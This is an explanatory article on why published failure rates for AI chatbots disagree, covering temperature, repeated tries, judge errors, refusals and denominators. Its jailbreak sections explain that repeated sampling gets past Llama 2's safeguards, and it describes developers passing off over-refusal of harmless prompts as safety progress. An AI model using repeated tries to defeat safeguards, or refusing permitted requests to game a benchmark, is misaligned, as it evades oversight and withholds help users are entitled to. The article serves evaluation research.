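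Other outlets calculated quite different totals from the same test. TechSpot rounded the error rate to one in ten and reported more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that half of searches show an Overview. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, has the lowest of these figures.

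| Outlet | Published total | Equivalent per day |
|---|---|---|
| TechSpot | more than 57 million an hour | about 1.4 billion |
| Chandler | 616.4 million a day | 616.4 million |
| The Decoder | millions an hour | at least 48 million |
| OECD | millions a day | at least 2 million |

The vaguer totals are minimums, so they don't strictly contradict the larger ones, but the first two totals can't both be right. The Search Engine Land article *Google AI Overviews* gives both "millions" a day and "tens of millions" an hour.

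### Harmless prompts in a "harmful" test

Reweighting assumes that every prompt belongs in the test. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts that Junjie Chu and colleagues had written to compare jailbreaks. Chu's team intended each prompt to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, with ten prompts for each of 16 kinds of violation. Even without a jailbreak, between 31% and 52% of the prompts "succeeded", depending on the model, and in some categories the figure was 80% or more. One of these categories was adult content, which included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering that request would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

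Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts about political activities with the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time. Answering one of the prompts would clearly violate the policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering the other two would clearly be allowed. A model that complied with all ten would get a failure rate of 100%, but the policy supports a rate of only 10% to 80%, depending on how many of the borderline cases count as violations.

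Much of the trouble comes from the wording of the prompts, many of which ask whether the model *can* do something, such as write campaign emails for different demographic groups, without giving details of the campaign. A model can answer yes and request more information, which is hardly a violation. Meta's Llama 3 did this with both harmless prompts and refused the one prompt that clearly called for a refusal, which was about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages.

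A defender of the test could reply that OpenAI's policy also prohibited "facilitating" political campaigning, so general advice might violate it, and that a model that offers to help may do so in its next message. Chouldechova and colleagues accept both points, which is why they call so many of the prompts borderline. The researchers all work for Microsoft, which has an interest in lower published failure rates, but they give their reasons for each of the ten prompts, so a sceptic can regrade them.

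The same prompts can also make a developer's model look safer than it is. If a new version of the model refuses to discuss dating apps, its failure rate on this test falls, and the developer can announce a safety improvement when the model has only become less helpful. A developer could also lower the failure rate by adding blatantly harmful requests that every model refuses.

Comparisons between kinds of harm can also mislead when the prompts are poorly matched. The prompts in one category may be much harder than those in another, so a higher failure rate on the harder set doesn't show that the model is weaker in that category. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that such a comparison would make sense if the prompts in each category followed the mix that real users send. The result would then describe failures in real use, though still not an inherent weakness of the model.

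### A mathematics test with only one right answer

In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had become much worse at recognising prime numbers. They asked its March and June versions 500 questions such as "Is 17077 a prime number?" Accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Over the same period, the accuracy of the older and weaker GPT-3.5 rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

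All 500 numbers in the study were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the study, reports a second test with 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it was composite. In most cases, neither version worked out the answer. The March version listed the possible divisors and then called the number prime without trying them.

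With equal numbers of primes and composites, both versions would have scored about 50%. Only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, the range of the test, are prime. If the two versions had kept to their usual guesses across that range, March would have scored about 11% and June about 89%, and the same change in the model would have looked like an enormous improvement. (They probably wouldn't have guessed so blindly on even numbers, which the reply left out.)

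Chen and colleagues were right that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, which matters to anyone whose software depends on it. But their data supported neither the description of the March version as "very good at identifying prime numbers" nor the popular conclusion that GPT-4 had lost an ability.

### OpenAI's estimate of political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) gave results from a stress test and from real use. For the stress test, OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics. The wording ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A model graded the answers for signs of bias, such as stating political opinions as its own or covering only one side. ChatGPT's models stayed close to neutral on mild questions but showed "moderate bias" on the charged ones. OpenAI then applied the same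 method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias.

The second figure is so low partly because most people aren't asking ChatGPT about politics, as OpenAI acknowledged. It did not publish the share of conversations that are political, so nobody can work out how often a political question gets a biased answer. Under OpenAI's estimate, up to 1% of answers to political questions could be biased if those answers made up 1% of all responses, and up to 10% could be if they made up 0.1%.

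Combining the two results doesn't solve this, because they are in different units. The stress test scores each answer's bias from 0 to 1, while the traffic estimate counts the responses with any sign of bias.

A critic could turn the 0.01% into an alarming total as easily as the Times did with Google's searches. The healthcare figures that OpenAI published in 2026 imply tens of billions of messages a week overall, and 0.01% of those is a few million. That total would be an upper bound, since OpenAI estimated "less than" 0.01%. Readers could learn no more from it than from the percentage about how ChatGPT answers a heated question on immigration. The stress test is a better measure of that, provided that its charged questions resemble the ones people ask.

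## How do temperature, repeated tries and product version change the result?

Two testers who use the same prompts can still get different failure rates from the same model. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a question that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one on the next try. The failure rate also depends on the settings, and on the date of the test because developers often change their products.

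### How temperature works

A language model writes its answer piece by piece (for simplicity, call each piece a word). At each step the model gives every possible next word a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a word at random. *Sampling temperature* is a setting that controls how much randomness enters this choice. If *z*ᵢ is the score of word *i* and *T* is the temperature, then:

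probability of word *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) ÷ the sum of exp(*z*/*T*) over all the words

Suppose a user asks the imaginary dosage chatbot whether it is safe to take another tablet now. The right answer is no, and the chatbot has only three words to choose from.

| Next word | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 4.5 | 90.0% | 70.3% |
| Perhaps | 2.2 | 9.0% | 22.3% |
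| Yes | 0 | 1.0% | 7.4% |

At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are about 90, 9 and 1, so "Yes" has about a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen. At temperature 2, the software first halves the scores. The exponentials become about 9.5, 3 and 1, and the chance of "Yes" rises to about 1 in 13.5. At temperature 0.5, "Yes" would come up about once in 8,000 tries. The formula doesn't work at temperature zero, so the software takes the word with the highest score, and "Yes" never appears.

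A low temperature isn't always safer. If the dangerous answer, "Yes", had the highest score, temperature zero would produce it every time, and a higher temperature would sometimes avoid it.

### From one try to many

The imaginary chatbot's any-of-20 rate of 88% assumed that every leading question carried the same risk. In general, a prompt that fails with probability *p* on each try, in a fresh conversation each time, has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ chance of failing at least once in *K* tries. Real prompts have different values of *p*, so the any-of-K rate for a whole test is an average:

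any-of-K rate = the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᴷ over all prompts *i*

A tester might instead put the average one-try rate into the formula. The answer will be too high unless every prompt has the same *p*, because extra tries make no difference to a prompt that has already failed or will never fail. The three chatbots below all have an average one-try rate of 10%.

| How the failures are spread | One try | Any of 5 | Any of 20 |
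|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 10% of the time | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| Half the prompts fail 20% of the time, half never | 10% | 34% | 49% |
| One prompt in ten always fails, the rest never | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Nobody can calculate the any-of-*K* rate from the one-try rate, or the reverse, without knowing how the failures are spread. Which rate matters depends on the user. A worried parent asks once, so the one-try rate is the better guide. Someone determined to get dangerous instructions will keep asking, so the any-of-*K* rate is more relevant. *K* should be roughly the number of tries that person would get before the developer suspended the account.

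Repeated tries also lead to more mistakes by the *judge*, the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as a failure. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as failures, about 39% of prompts that produce only harmless answers will show at least one false failure in 50 tries.

### 392 tries against one

Huang and colleagues tested two ways of getting past the safeguards of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, and reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an older one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that these two rates measured different things. For its own method, Huang's team collected 392 answers to each prompt, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and a separate judge decided whether it was a success. For the older method, the team collected one answer per prompt.

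With 392 tries, a prompt that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Even a method that worked one time in a thousand on every prompt would score 32% this way, slightly more than the older method scored with one try. The two published figures therefore can't show which method works better.

Huang's team may still have been right. The older method also took a lot of computation, since it refined each prompt over 500 steps before collecting a single answer, and someone could reasonably argue for comparing the two methods with equal computation. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving both methods 392 tries, with the older method using 392 of the 500 intermediate versions of each prompt.

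They then ran their own experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, with 100 prompts and 49 answers to each prompt under each of the 49 settings. The one-try rate stayed near 0.2 at most settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. The any-of-49 rate rose with temperature. The one-try result partly contradicts Huang's team, which had concluded that some settings make the model more vulnerable on a single try.

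The two rates can diverge like this because a higher temperature spreads the successes over more prompts. Many prompts that had often succeeded did so less often, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. For example, if two of ten prompts always succeed at a low temperature and the other eight never do, both rates are 20%. If the two succeed 60% of the time at a higher temperature and the eight 10% of the time, the one-try rate is still 20%, but the any-of-49 rate is over 99%.

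Chouldechova and colleagues also sent the 160 unmodified prompts from Chu's team to the smaller Llama 2 model, 50 times each at temperature 2.0. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. Chu's team had tried each unmodified prompt once on the same model and reported 31%. The best jailbreak that Chu's team tested had reached 88%, with about 50 tries, and most of the others were below 60%.

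The 83% and the 88% came from different judges, so they aren't strictly comparable. The 83% also isn't a rate of dangerous answers, since many of those prompts were harmless. But a developer or tester who claims that an elaborate method defeats a model's safeguards should first show that it does better than asking the plain question the same number of times. Llama 2 is an old model, so none of these rates should be applied to current ones.

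### When the developer asks only once

A developer can get a low number by running each prompt once at temperature zero and presenting the result as the product's behaviour. In the tablet example, that test would never produce "Yes". If the public version ran at temperature 1 and 5,000 people asked the question in a day, about 50 would get "Yes". The developer could also test the product with its strictest filter on, even though many customers use it without one.

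Testing at temperature zero removes most of the random variation, so engineers can more easily see whether a change to the model changed its answers. The result is misleading only when the developer describes it as what customers get.

Other settings are now often more worth arguing about than temperature. People who use a chatbot's app generally can't change the temperature, and in 2024 OpenAI launched o1, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering, with the temperature fixed at 1. Reasoning models may instead have an effort setting, which controls how much of this working they do. Results also depend on the *system prompt* (standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation) and on tools such as web search. Test software can set any of these without the tester noticing.

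Web search is particularly important for questions about current events. In April 2026, Anthropic described a test of its Claude models on more than 200 questions about the US midterm elections, each in three wordings. Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time, and Anthropic concluded that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information". In June 2026, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni put 150 voting questions in English to Sonnet 4.6 with web search enabled for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), and judged 64% of the answers accurate and complete. These results don't contradict each other, because Anthropic measured how often the models searched, and a model can search and still answer badly.

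De la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked each question once and left the temperature at each developer's default. They warn that this gives only a snapshot. One try per prompt can't show whether a particular answer would be the same next time, but it is enough to estimate an average one-try rate, because good and bad luck on individual prompts tend to cancel out. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 89% on the English questions. With 150 answers each, its 25-point lead over Sonnet is very unlikely to be luck, but its lead of about five points over Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash could easily be luck.

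### The dispute over Claude's voting answers

Shortly before the midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published a less flattering test of seven AI products. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9% of answers about how to vote, in an October sample, were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact. They judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated in one voting answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. (The project had collected 151,872 answers by then, but most of its questions were about candidates and races, so that total is not the denominator of the 13.9%.)

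According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026), Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which programmers use to send prompts to a model from their own software. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web version.

Anthropic's objection is plausible in principle. De la Fuente and colleagues raise the same problem about their own test, which reached five of the six models through developer interfaces that they say may lack the consumer apps' system prompts, filters and election safeguards. VOA reported that Meta made a similar complaint in 2024, when researchers tested its Llama 2 model through a developer interface instead of the public Meta AI product.

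But the difference between the interfaces would have to be large to explain Claude's result. Suppose half of Claude's answers came through the developer interface, and the web version was wrong one time in ten, like ChatGPT. The developer interface would then need an error rate of about 57% to bring the overall rate to one in three. If only a fifth of the answers came through the developer interface, it couldn't account for the whole gap even if all of those answers were wrong.

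The nonprofit's reply is a good answer if the web test was big enough, but "comparable" could cover a wide range. If the testers had checked 100 answers on the web and found a third of them wrong, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 25% to 43%, so the web version could be noticeably better without the testers detecting it. The two error rates and the number of answers behind each would largely settle the matter. Anthropic could also put the same questions to its own app and publish the answers.

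Even if the web version did much better, the result from the developer interface would still matter, because companies build their own products on that interface. But it wouldn't describe what a voter sees in the Claude app.

The product was also changing at the time. On October 15, The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that Claude would begin to use a database run by Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit, to help people with questions such as where to vote. An answer from early October and one from Election Day may therefore have come from quite different versions of Claude, so neither Anthropic nor the auditor can use a result from one date to show how Claude answered on the other.

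Other tests that year show how quickly such numbers go out of date. In follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan for States United's *AI and Elections*, the error rates of ChatGPT and Google's AI had fallen to zero, according to CyberScoop. Yet ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in primaries for governor 88.9% of the time. Someone could therefore cite a real test to support a failure rate of 0%, 10% or 88.9% for ChatGPT on election questions in 2026.

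Dates affect the developer's figures just as much. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported that about 0.51% of US conversations in the Claude app during a recent week were specifically about elections or voting. The share on Election Day was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If Anthropic divided the number of conversations with voting errors by the total number of conversations, the result would be about ten times as high on Election Day, even if Claude answered voting questions just as well.

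### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers the answers to 22 of these questions, ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, but the fact checkers found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a case where one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

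A chatbot's answer can change even when the product hasn't. If a chatbot gets a question wrong 30% of the time at random, it will be wrong on Sunday and right on Monday in 21% of weeks. A tester could publish Sunday's answer and the developer could reply with Monday's, and neither would have shown much. The developer might believe it had fixed the problem. To be reasonably sure, it would need nine correct answers in a row, since a chatbot that still failed 30% of the time would manage that only 4% of the time. For a failure that occurs 10% of the time, the developer would need 29 correct answers in a row.

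Asking the chatbot ten times a day, rather than once, would help to separate random variation from real changes to the product. If it gives seven right answers and three wrong ones every day, the variation is probably random. Ten wrong answers on Sunday followed by ten right ones on Monday would suggest that something had changed.

A chatbot that searches the web can change its answer because a web page has changed, even if the model is the same. It can also keep repeating an error that a page hasn't corrected. On October 20, 2026, the polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted to fabricating survey data. In *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, Innovating for the Public Good (2026) found Wedgewood's polls in 869 of the AI answers it had collected, on 83 of the 85 days of collection. Most of these answers cited websites that compile polls. Once those websites removed the fake data, a new test could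 give better results without the developer having done anything. However, publishing a correction doesn't always change the answers. Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims both before and after its fact checkers had written about them.

News can also change models' answers over a longer period. Sarah Cen, now at Carnegie Mellon University, led the *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), which tracked the traits that models associated with the candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that Biden's scores fell for almost every adjective except "incompetent" after Kamala Harris replaced him as the Democratic candidate. The researchers caution that the news didn't necessarily cause such shifts. Whatever the cause, a tester who measured political bias in June and a developer who measured it in September could have disagreed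 without either making a mistake.

### What a report has to state

A reader can't interpret a failure rate without knowing the product and version, the dates, the interface, the settings and the number of tries. All of this fits in a few lines. A tester might write:

> From 5 to 9 October 2026, we put 200 questions to the free web version of the chatbot, labelled 3.2, using new accounts in Ohio. We left every setting at its default, with web search available. We asked each question ten times, in separate conversations, and we attach all 2,000 answers.

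A developer's report needs the same details and should also state whether customers get the configuration the developer tested. Outsiders often can't know which version of a model an app uses, or whether the developer changed the system prompt during their test, unless the developer tells them.

The attached answers matter because they let each side calculate the other's preferred rate. If a prompt failed on *c* of *n* tries, the any-of-K estimate for any *K* up to *n* is:

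1 − C(*n* − *c*, *K*) ÷ C(*n*, *K*)

Here C(*n*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* tries from *n*. For a prompt that failed on 5 of 50 tries, the one-try rate is 10% and the any-of-10 rate is 69%. Someone who knows only that the prompt failed at least once in 50 tries can't calculate either rate. Chouldechova and colleagues ran into this problem with the jailbreak studies, whose logs weren't detailed enough for a reanalysis, so they had to run the experiments again.

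Some answers, such as a workable plan for an attack, are too dangerous to publish. In that case the tester can publish the result of every try and give the text of the answers only to the developer or to an adjudicator both sides trust.

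## What counts as a failure, and out of how many?

Two people can publish very different failure rates from the same stored answers if they disagree about which answers count as failures or which total to divide by.

### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

The judge is often another language model, because people are too slow and expensive to grade thousands of answers. Two numbers describe its mistakes. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge marks as failures. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly marks as failures. If a system's true failure rate is *α*, the judge will on average report:

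measured rate = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. Both systems in their example truly fail half the time, and the judge gets 80% of its verdicts right on each. These error rates produce the result:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
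| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured failure rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge is stricter with system B, flagging more of B's real failures but also more of its good answers. These two differences cancel out in the judge's accuracy, but both raise B's measured failure rate. So a tester who reports only that the judge is 80% accurate hasn't shown that the comparison is fair.

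Real judges can disagree even more than this. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that worked on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%, which reverses the models' ranking. For another jailbreak, a judge that looks for set phrases found no successes on any model, while a newer judge found success rates of up to 43%. A developer could cite the first judge's results, and a tester could cite the second's.

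Judge errors matter most when failures are rare. The imaginary dosage chatbot gives dangerous answers to 0.2% of dosage questions. A judge that catches 90% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags only 1% of the good ones would give a failure rate of about 1.2%, about six times the true rate, and about 85% of the flagged answers would be good. A more lenient judge can err in the developer's favour. If it flags no good answers but misses half of the dangerous ones, the measured rate will be 0.1%.

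### Correcting the judge with hand labels

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula can be turned round:

*α* = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This gives (60% − 30%) ÷ 60% = 50% for system B and (46% − 16%) ÷ 60% = 50% for system A. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI judges and add a confidence interval in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

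To estimate the judge's error rates, people grade a sample of the answers by hand. Suppose the judge has graded 2,000 answers from system B and marked 60% as failures. Experts then label 200 of them, picked at random. They find 100 real failures, 90 of which the judge caught, and 100 acceptable answers, 30 of which the judge had marked as failures. The corrected failure rate is 50%. Lee and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty gives a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 60%.

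But the experts' 200 labels alone give an estimate of 50%, with a narrower interval of about 43% to 57%. With a judge this poor, the tester would do better to ignore its verdicts and publish the experts' labels. A judge with a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 3% would be worth keeping, since the corrected interval would be about 47% to 53%.

Rare failures are again the hard case. If experts check 300 good answers and the judge flagged none of them, its FPR could be as high as 1%, by the rule of three. For the dosage chatbot, 1% is five times the failure rate the tester is trying to measure. It would be more useful for people to check the answers the judge flagged, plus a sample of the others to look for failures it missed.

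Testers can also go wrong by using one system's labels to correct another's score. If the tester in the example applied B's error rates to A, A's corrected failure rate would be (46% − 30%) ÷ 60%, or 27%, and the gap between two equally safe systems would grow from 14 points to 23. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions and found that correcting with shared labels favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately on each model, which gives up some of the savings from using an AI judge.

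Researchers who correct for a classifier's errors don't always have labels for every kind of case. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, used an AI classifier to decide which of 65,704 pairs of review items were similar, then corrected for its errors using a hand-labelled sample. The classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones in that sample. None of the hand-labelled pairs came from two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume that the error rates also held for those, which they called "plausible but untested". Disclosing this assumption lets readers see where the correction might fail.

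### When people disagree about the label

All of this assumes that people can recognize a failure. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), mental health clinicians who rated the same responses agreed on whether they were desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Where experts disagree, no formula can correct a judge's ratings, because there is no shared standard to correct them to.

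A dispute over the standard arose in August 2026. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, wrote 30 questions based on falsehoods spread by Russia, China and Iran. NPR checked whether each answer opened with an accurate reply or challenged the false premise, whether it analysed the claim correctly at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three was a "debunk", one that did none was a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled", which NPR also counted as a failure.

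Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the claims, but Google still objected that many of the "so-called 'failed' responses provided useful context and links". One answer from Meta AI shows why it is hard to settle what counts as a failure. It presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers as something a French magazine had reported. Someone who read only the opening would be misled, because the answer gave no reason for doubt until the sixth paragraph, where it said it couldn't find official confirmation.

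NPR used a narrower rule to compare AI tools with ordinary search results, counting a failure only when the falsehood went completely unchallenged. That seems sensible, since a list of links has no opening sentence to grade. But a reader could easily apply a number from one comparison to the other.

### Refusals and "I don't know"

A chatbot that declines to answer hasn't given a wrong answer, or a right one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of its models on SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions that Oumi later put to Google. Out of every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong and declined 52. The older o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong and declined one. The failure rate depends on what happens to the refusals:

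| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | wrong ÷ all | 26% | 75% |
| Exclude them | wrong ÷ attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Count them as failures | (wrong + declined) ÷ all | 78% | 76% |
| Divide by everything not answered correctly | wrong ÷ (wrong + declined) | 33% | 99% |

The cautious model looks far better in three rows and slightly worse in the other. OpenAI argues that scoreboards based only on accuracy, which treat a refusal as no better than a wrong answer, encourage developers to build models that guess.

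Wei and colleagues reported several rates for SimpleQA: the shares of all questions that a model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and did not attempt, and the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly. They also combined the two shares of correct answers into a single score, but warned that a model could still raise that score by guessing. They suggested subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer to address this.

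*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis that adopts this idea. The score is 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions, so a refusal neither adds nor subtracts points. On the 100 SimpleQA questions above, the cautious model would score −4 and the other −51. Jackson and colleagues admit that a model that declined every question would have scored zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they tested. They also tell the model before each question that declining is better than being wrong, which most users never do.

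Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which uses the calculation in the table's last row but adds partly correct answers to the denominator. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67, so it gets about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%. A competitor could truthfully advertise that the leading model has a hallucination rate above 50%, and most people would take this to mean that it makes up more than half of its answers. But the rate covers only the 21% of questions that the model fails to get right. A low rate also doesn't show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%, because it seldom guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

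NewsGuard sorts chatbots' answers about false news claims into debunks, non-responses and misinformation. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, an answer that repeats the claim "only with a caveat urging caution" counts as misinformation. Its "fail rate" adds misinformation and non-responses together. This led to an odd result in NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025), which compared August 2024 with August 2025:

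| Measure | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| False claims, out of all prompts | 18% | 35% |
| False claims, out of attempted answers | about 26% | 35% |
| False claims and non-responses, out of all prompts | 49% | 35% |

The chatbots had stopped declining to answer. They did nearly twice as badly by the first measure but considerably better by the last. NewsGuard wrote in its subtitle that the "average fail rate doubles", although the fail rate by its usual definition had fallen. It explained both figures in the text below, so the subtitle looks more careless than deliberately misleading. A developer could have been just as selective by announcing that failures had dropped from 49% to 35%.

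No single way of counting refusals suits every case. NewsGuard's *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor* defends counting non-responses as failures by arguing that a chatbot that avoids news questions is "an incomplete product". That is reasonable for someone who wants help checking a rumour, but a person who gets no answer may look elsewhere instead of believing a confident falsehood. And when somebody asks for help with a bombing, a refusal is the correct answer.

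An automatic grader sometimes can't reliably detect whether a model declined to answer. Haas and colleagues graded the same answers ten times each with SimpleQA's grader and examined those whose grades varied most. Many were hedges or soft refusals, such as a reply that a television character had worked somewhere for "a very long time". Misgrading such an answer can change both the number of failures and the number of attempts.

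A product may also produce no answer to grade. In NPR's test, Bing showed AI summaries for at most 14 of the 30 questions, and most of those summaries failed to debunk the claim. Measured against all 30 questions, the failure rate was therefore under half. The questions with failed summaries that NPR passed to Microsoft no longer produce a summary. This protects users from those answers, but it would also lower Bing's failure rate per summary in a repeat of the test, even if no summary got better.

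### Messages, conversations, users and weeks

Developers can calculate rates from real use as well as from tests, which gives them more denominators to choose from. Suppose 1,000 people use a medical chatbot in one week and have 5,000 conversations containing 40,000 messages. Of these, 2,000 messages ask about doses, and the chatbot declines to answer half of those. It gives 40 dangerous answers across 20 conversations with ten people.

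| Share | Rate | What the rate conceals |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 1,000 attempted answers | 4% | How often the chatbot declined |
| 40 of 2,000 dosage prompts | 2% | Whether the other answers were good or just refusals |
| 40 of 40,000 messages | 0.1% | How few messages were about doses |
| 20 of 5,000 conversations | 0.4% | How many dangerous answers each conversation contained |
| 10 of 1,000 weekly users | 1% | How often it happened to each person |

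The weekly rate also doesn't show whether the same people are affected every week. If the same 1,000 people used the chatbot all year and ten received dangerous answers each week, the share who received at least one during the year could be anywhere from 1% to 52%.

In its 2025 announcement on sensitive conversations, OpenAI used two of these denominators, estimating the shares of users and of messages that showed signs of mental distress. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the user shares into numbers of people, using a figure of roughly 800 million weekly users.

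| Possible signs | Weekly users | People a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

A reader who sees only "0.15%" may not realize that this is more people than live in many large cities. On its own, "1.2 million" can be mistaken for the number of people whom ChatGPT harmed or answered badly, when OpenAI was describing people who showed signs of distress. The totals also don't show how common suicidal thoughts are among people who don't use ChatGPT. Because the categories overlap, adding them up would count some people twice.

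The message rates are lower than the user rates partly because people in distress also write about other things. If the people showing signs of psychosis or mania send an average number of messages, about one in seven of their messages contains such a sign. The two suicide rates aren't directly comparable, because the user figure covers only explicit signs and the message figure also includes implicit ones. Counting by message can also miss danger that is apparent only across several messages. OpenAI has written that signals can be "spread across messages", but it gave no figure per conversation.

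All of these estimates depend on a detector, and OpenAI warned that false positives are hard to avoid with anything so rare. If one message in 10,000 shows a real sign, a detector that catches 90% of real signs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other messages will flag about 11 messages for every real sign. OpenAI didn't give its detector's error rates in the announcement, so outsiders can't correct the estimates for these errors.

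OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It didn't give the rate before or after the update for real traffic, so the fall could have been from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on the subject, 91% of the new model's responses met the standard, compared with 77% before. OpenAI had picked these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the 9% failure rate can't be applied to real traffic. A critic who multiplied it by 1.2 million people and announced 108,000 bad responses a week would repeat the mistake in the AI Overviews extrapolation.

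### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over denominators began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had not been charged with a new crime within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones as medium or high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a given score meant much the same for both races. Among defendants whom COMPAS had rated medium or high risk, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white ones went on to reoffend.

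Both sides had calculated correctly. The base rates differed: about half of the Black defendants reoffended, against about two fifths of the white ones. A simplified example with 1,000 people in each group shows the effect:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 500 | 400 |
| High risk, reoffended | 450 | 300 |
| High risk, did not reoffend | 300 | 200 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 50 | 100 |
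| Low risk, did not reoffend | 200 | 400 |
| Northpointe's measure: reoffenders among those rated high risk | 450 ÷ 750 = 60% | 300 ÷ 500 = 60% |
| ProPublica's measure: high-risk ratings among those who did not reoffend | 300 ÷ 500 = 60% | 200 ÷ 600 = 33% |

A low-risk rating also means the same in both groups, since 20% of the people who got one in each group reoffended. Yet people in group A who would not reoffend are nearly twice as likely to get a high-risk rating as those in the other group.

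Alexandra Chouldechova, who later co-wrote the critique of jailbreak comparisons, published the general relationship in 2017. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends and *V* is the share of its high-risk members who do, then:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × TPR

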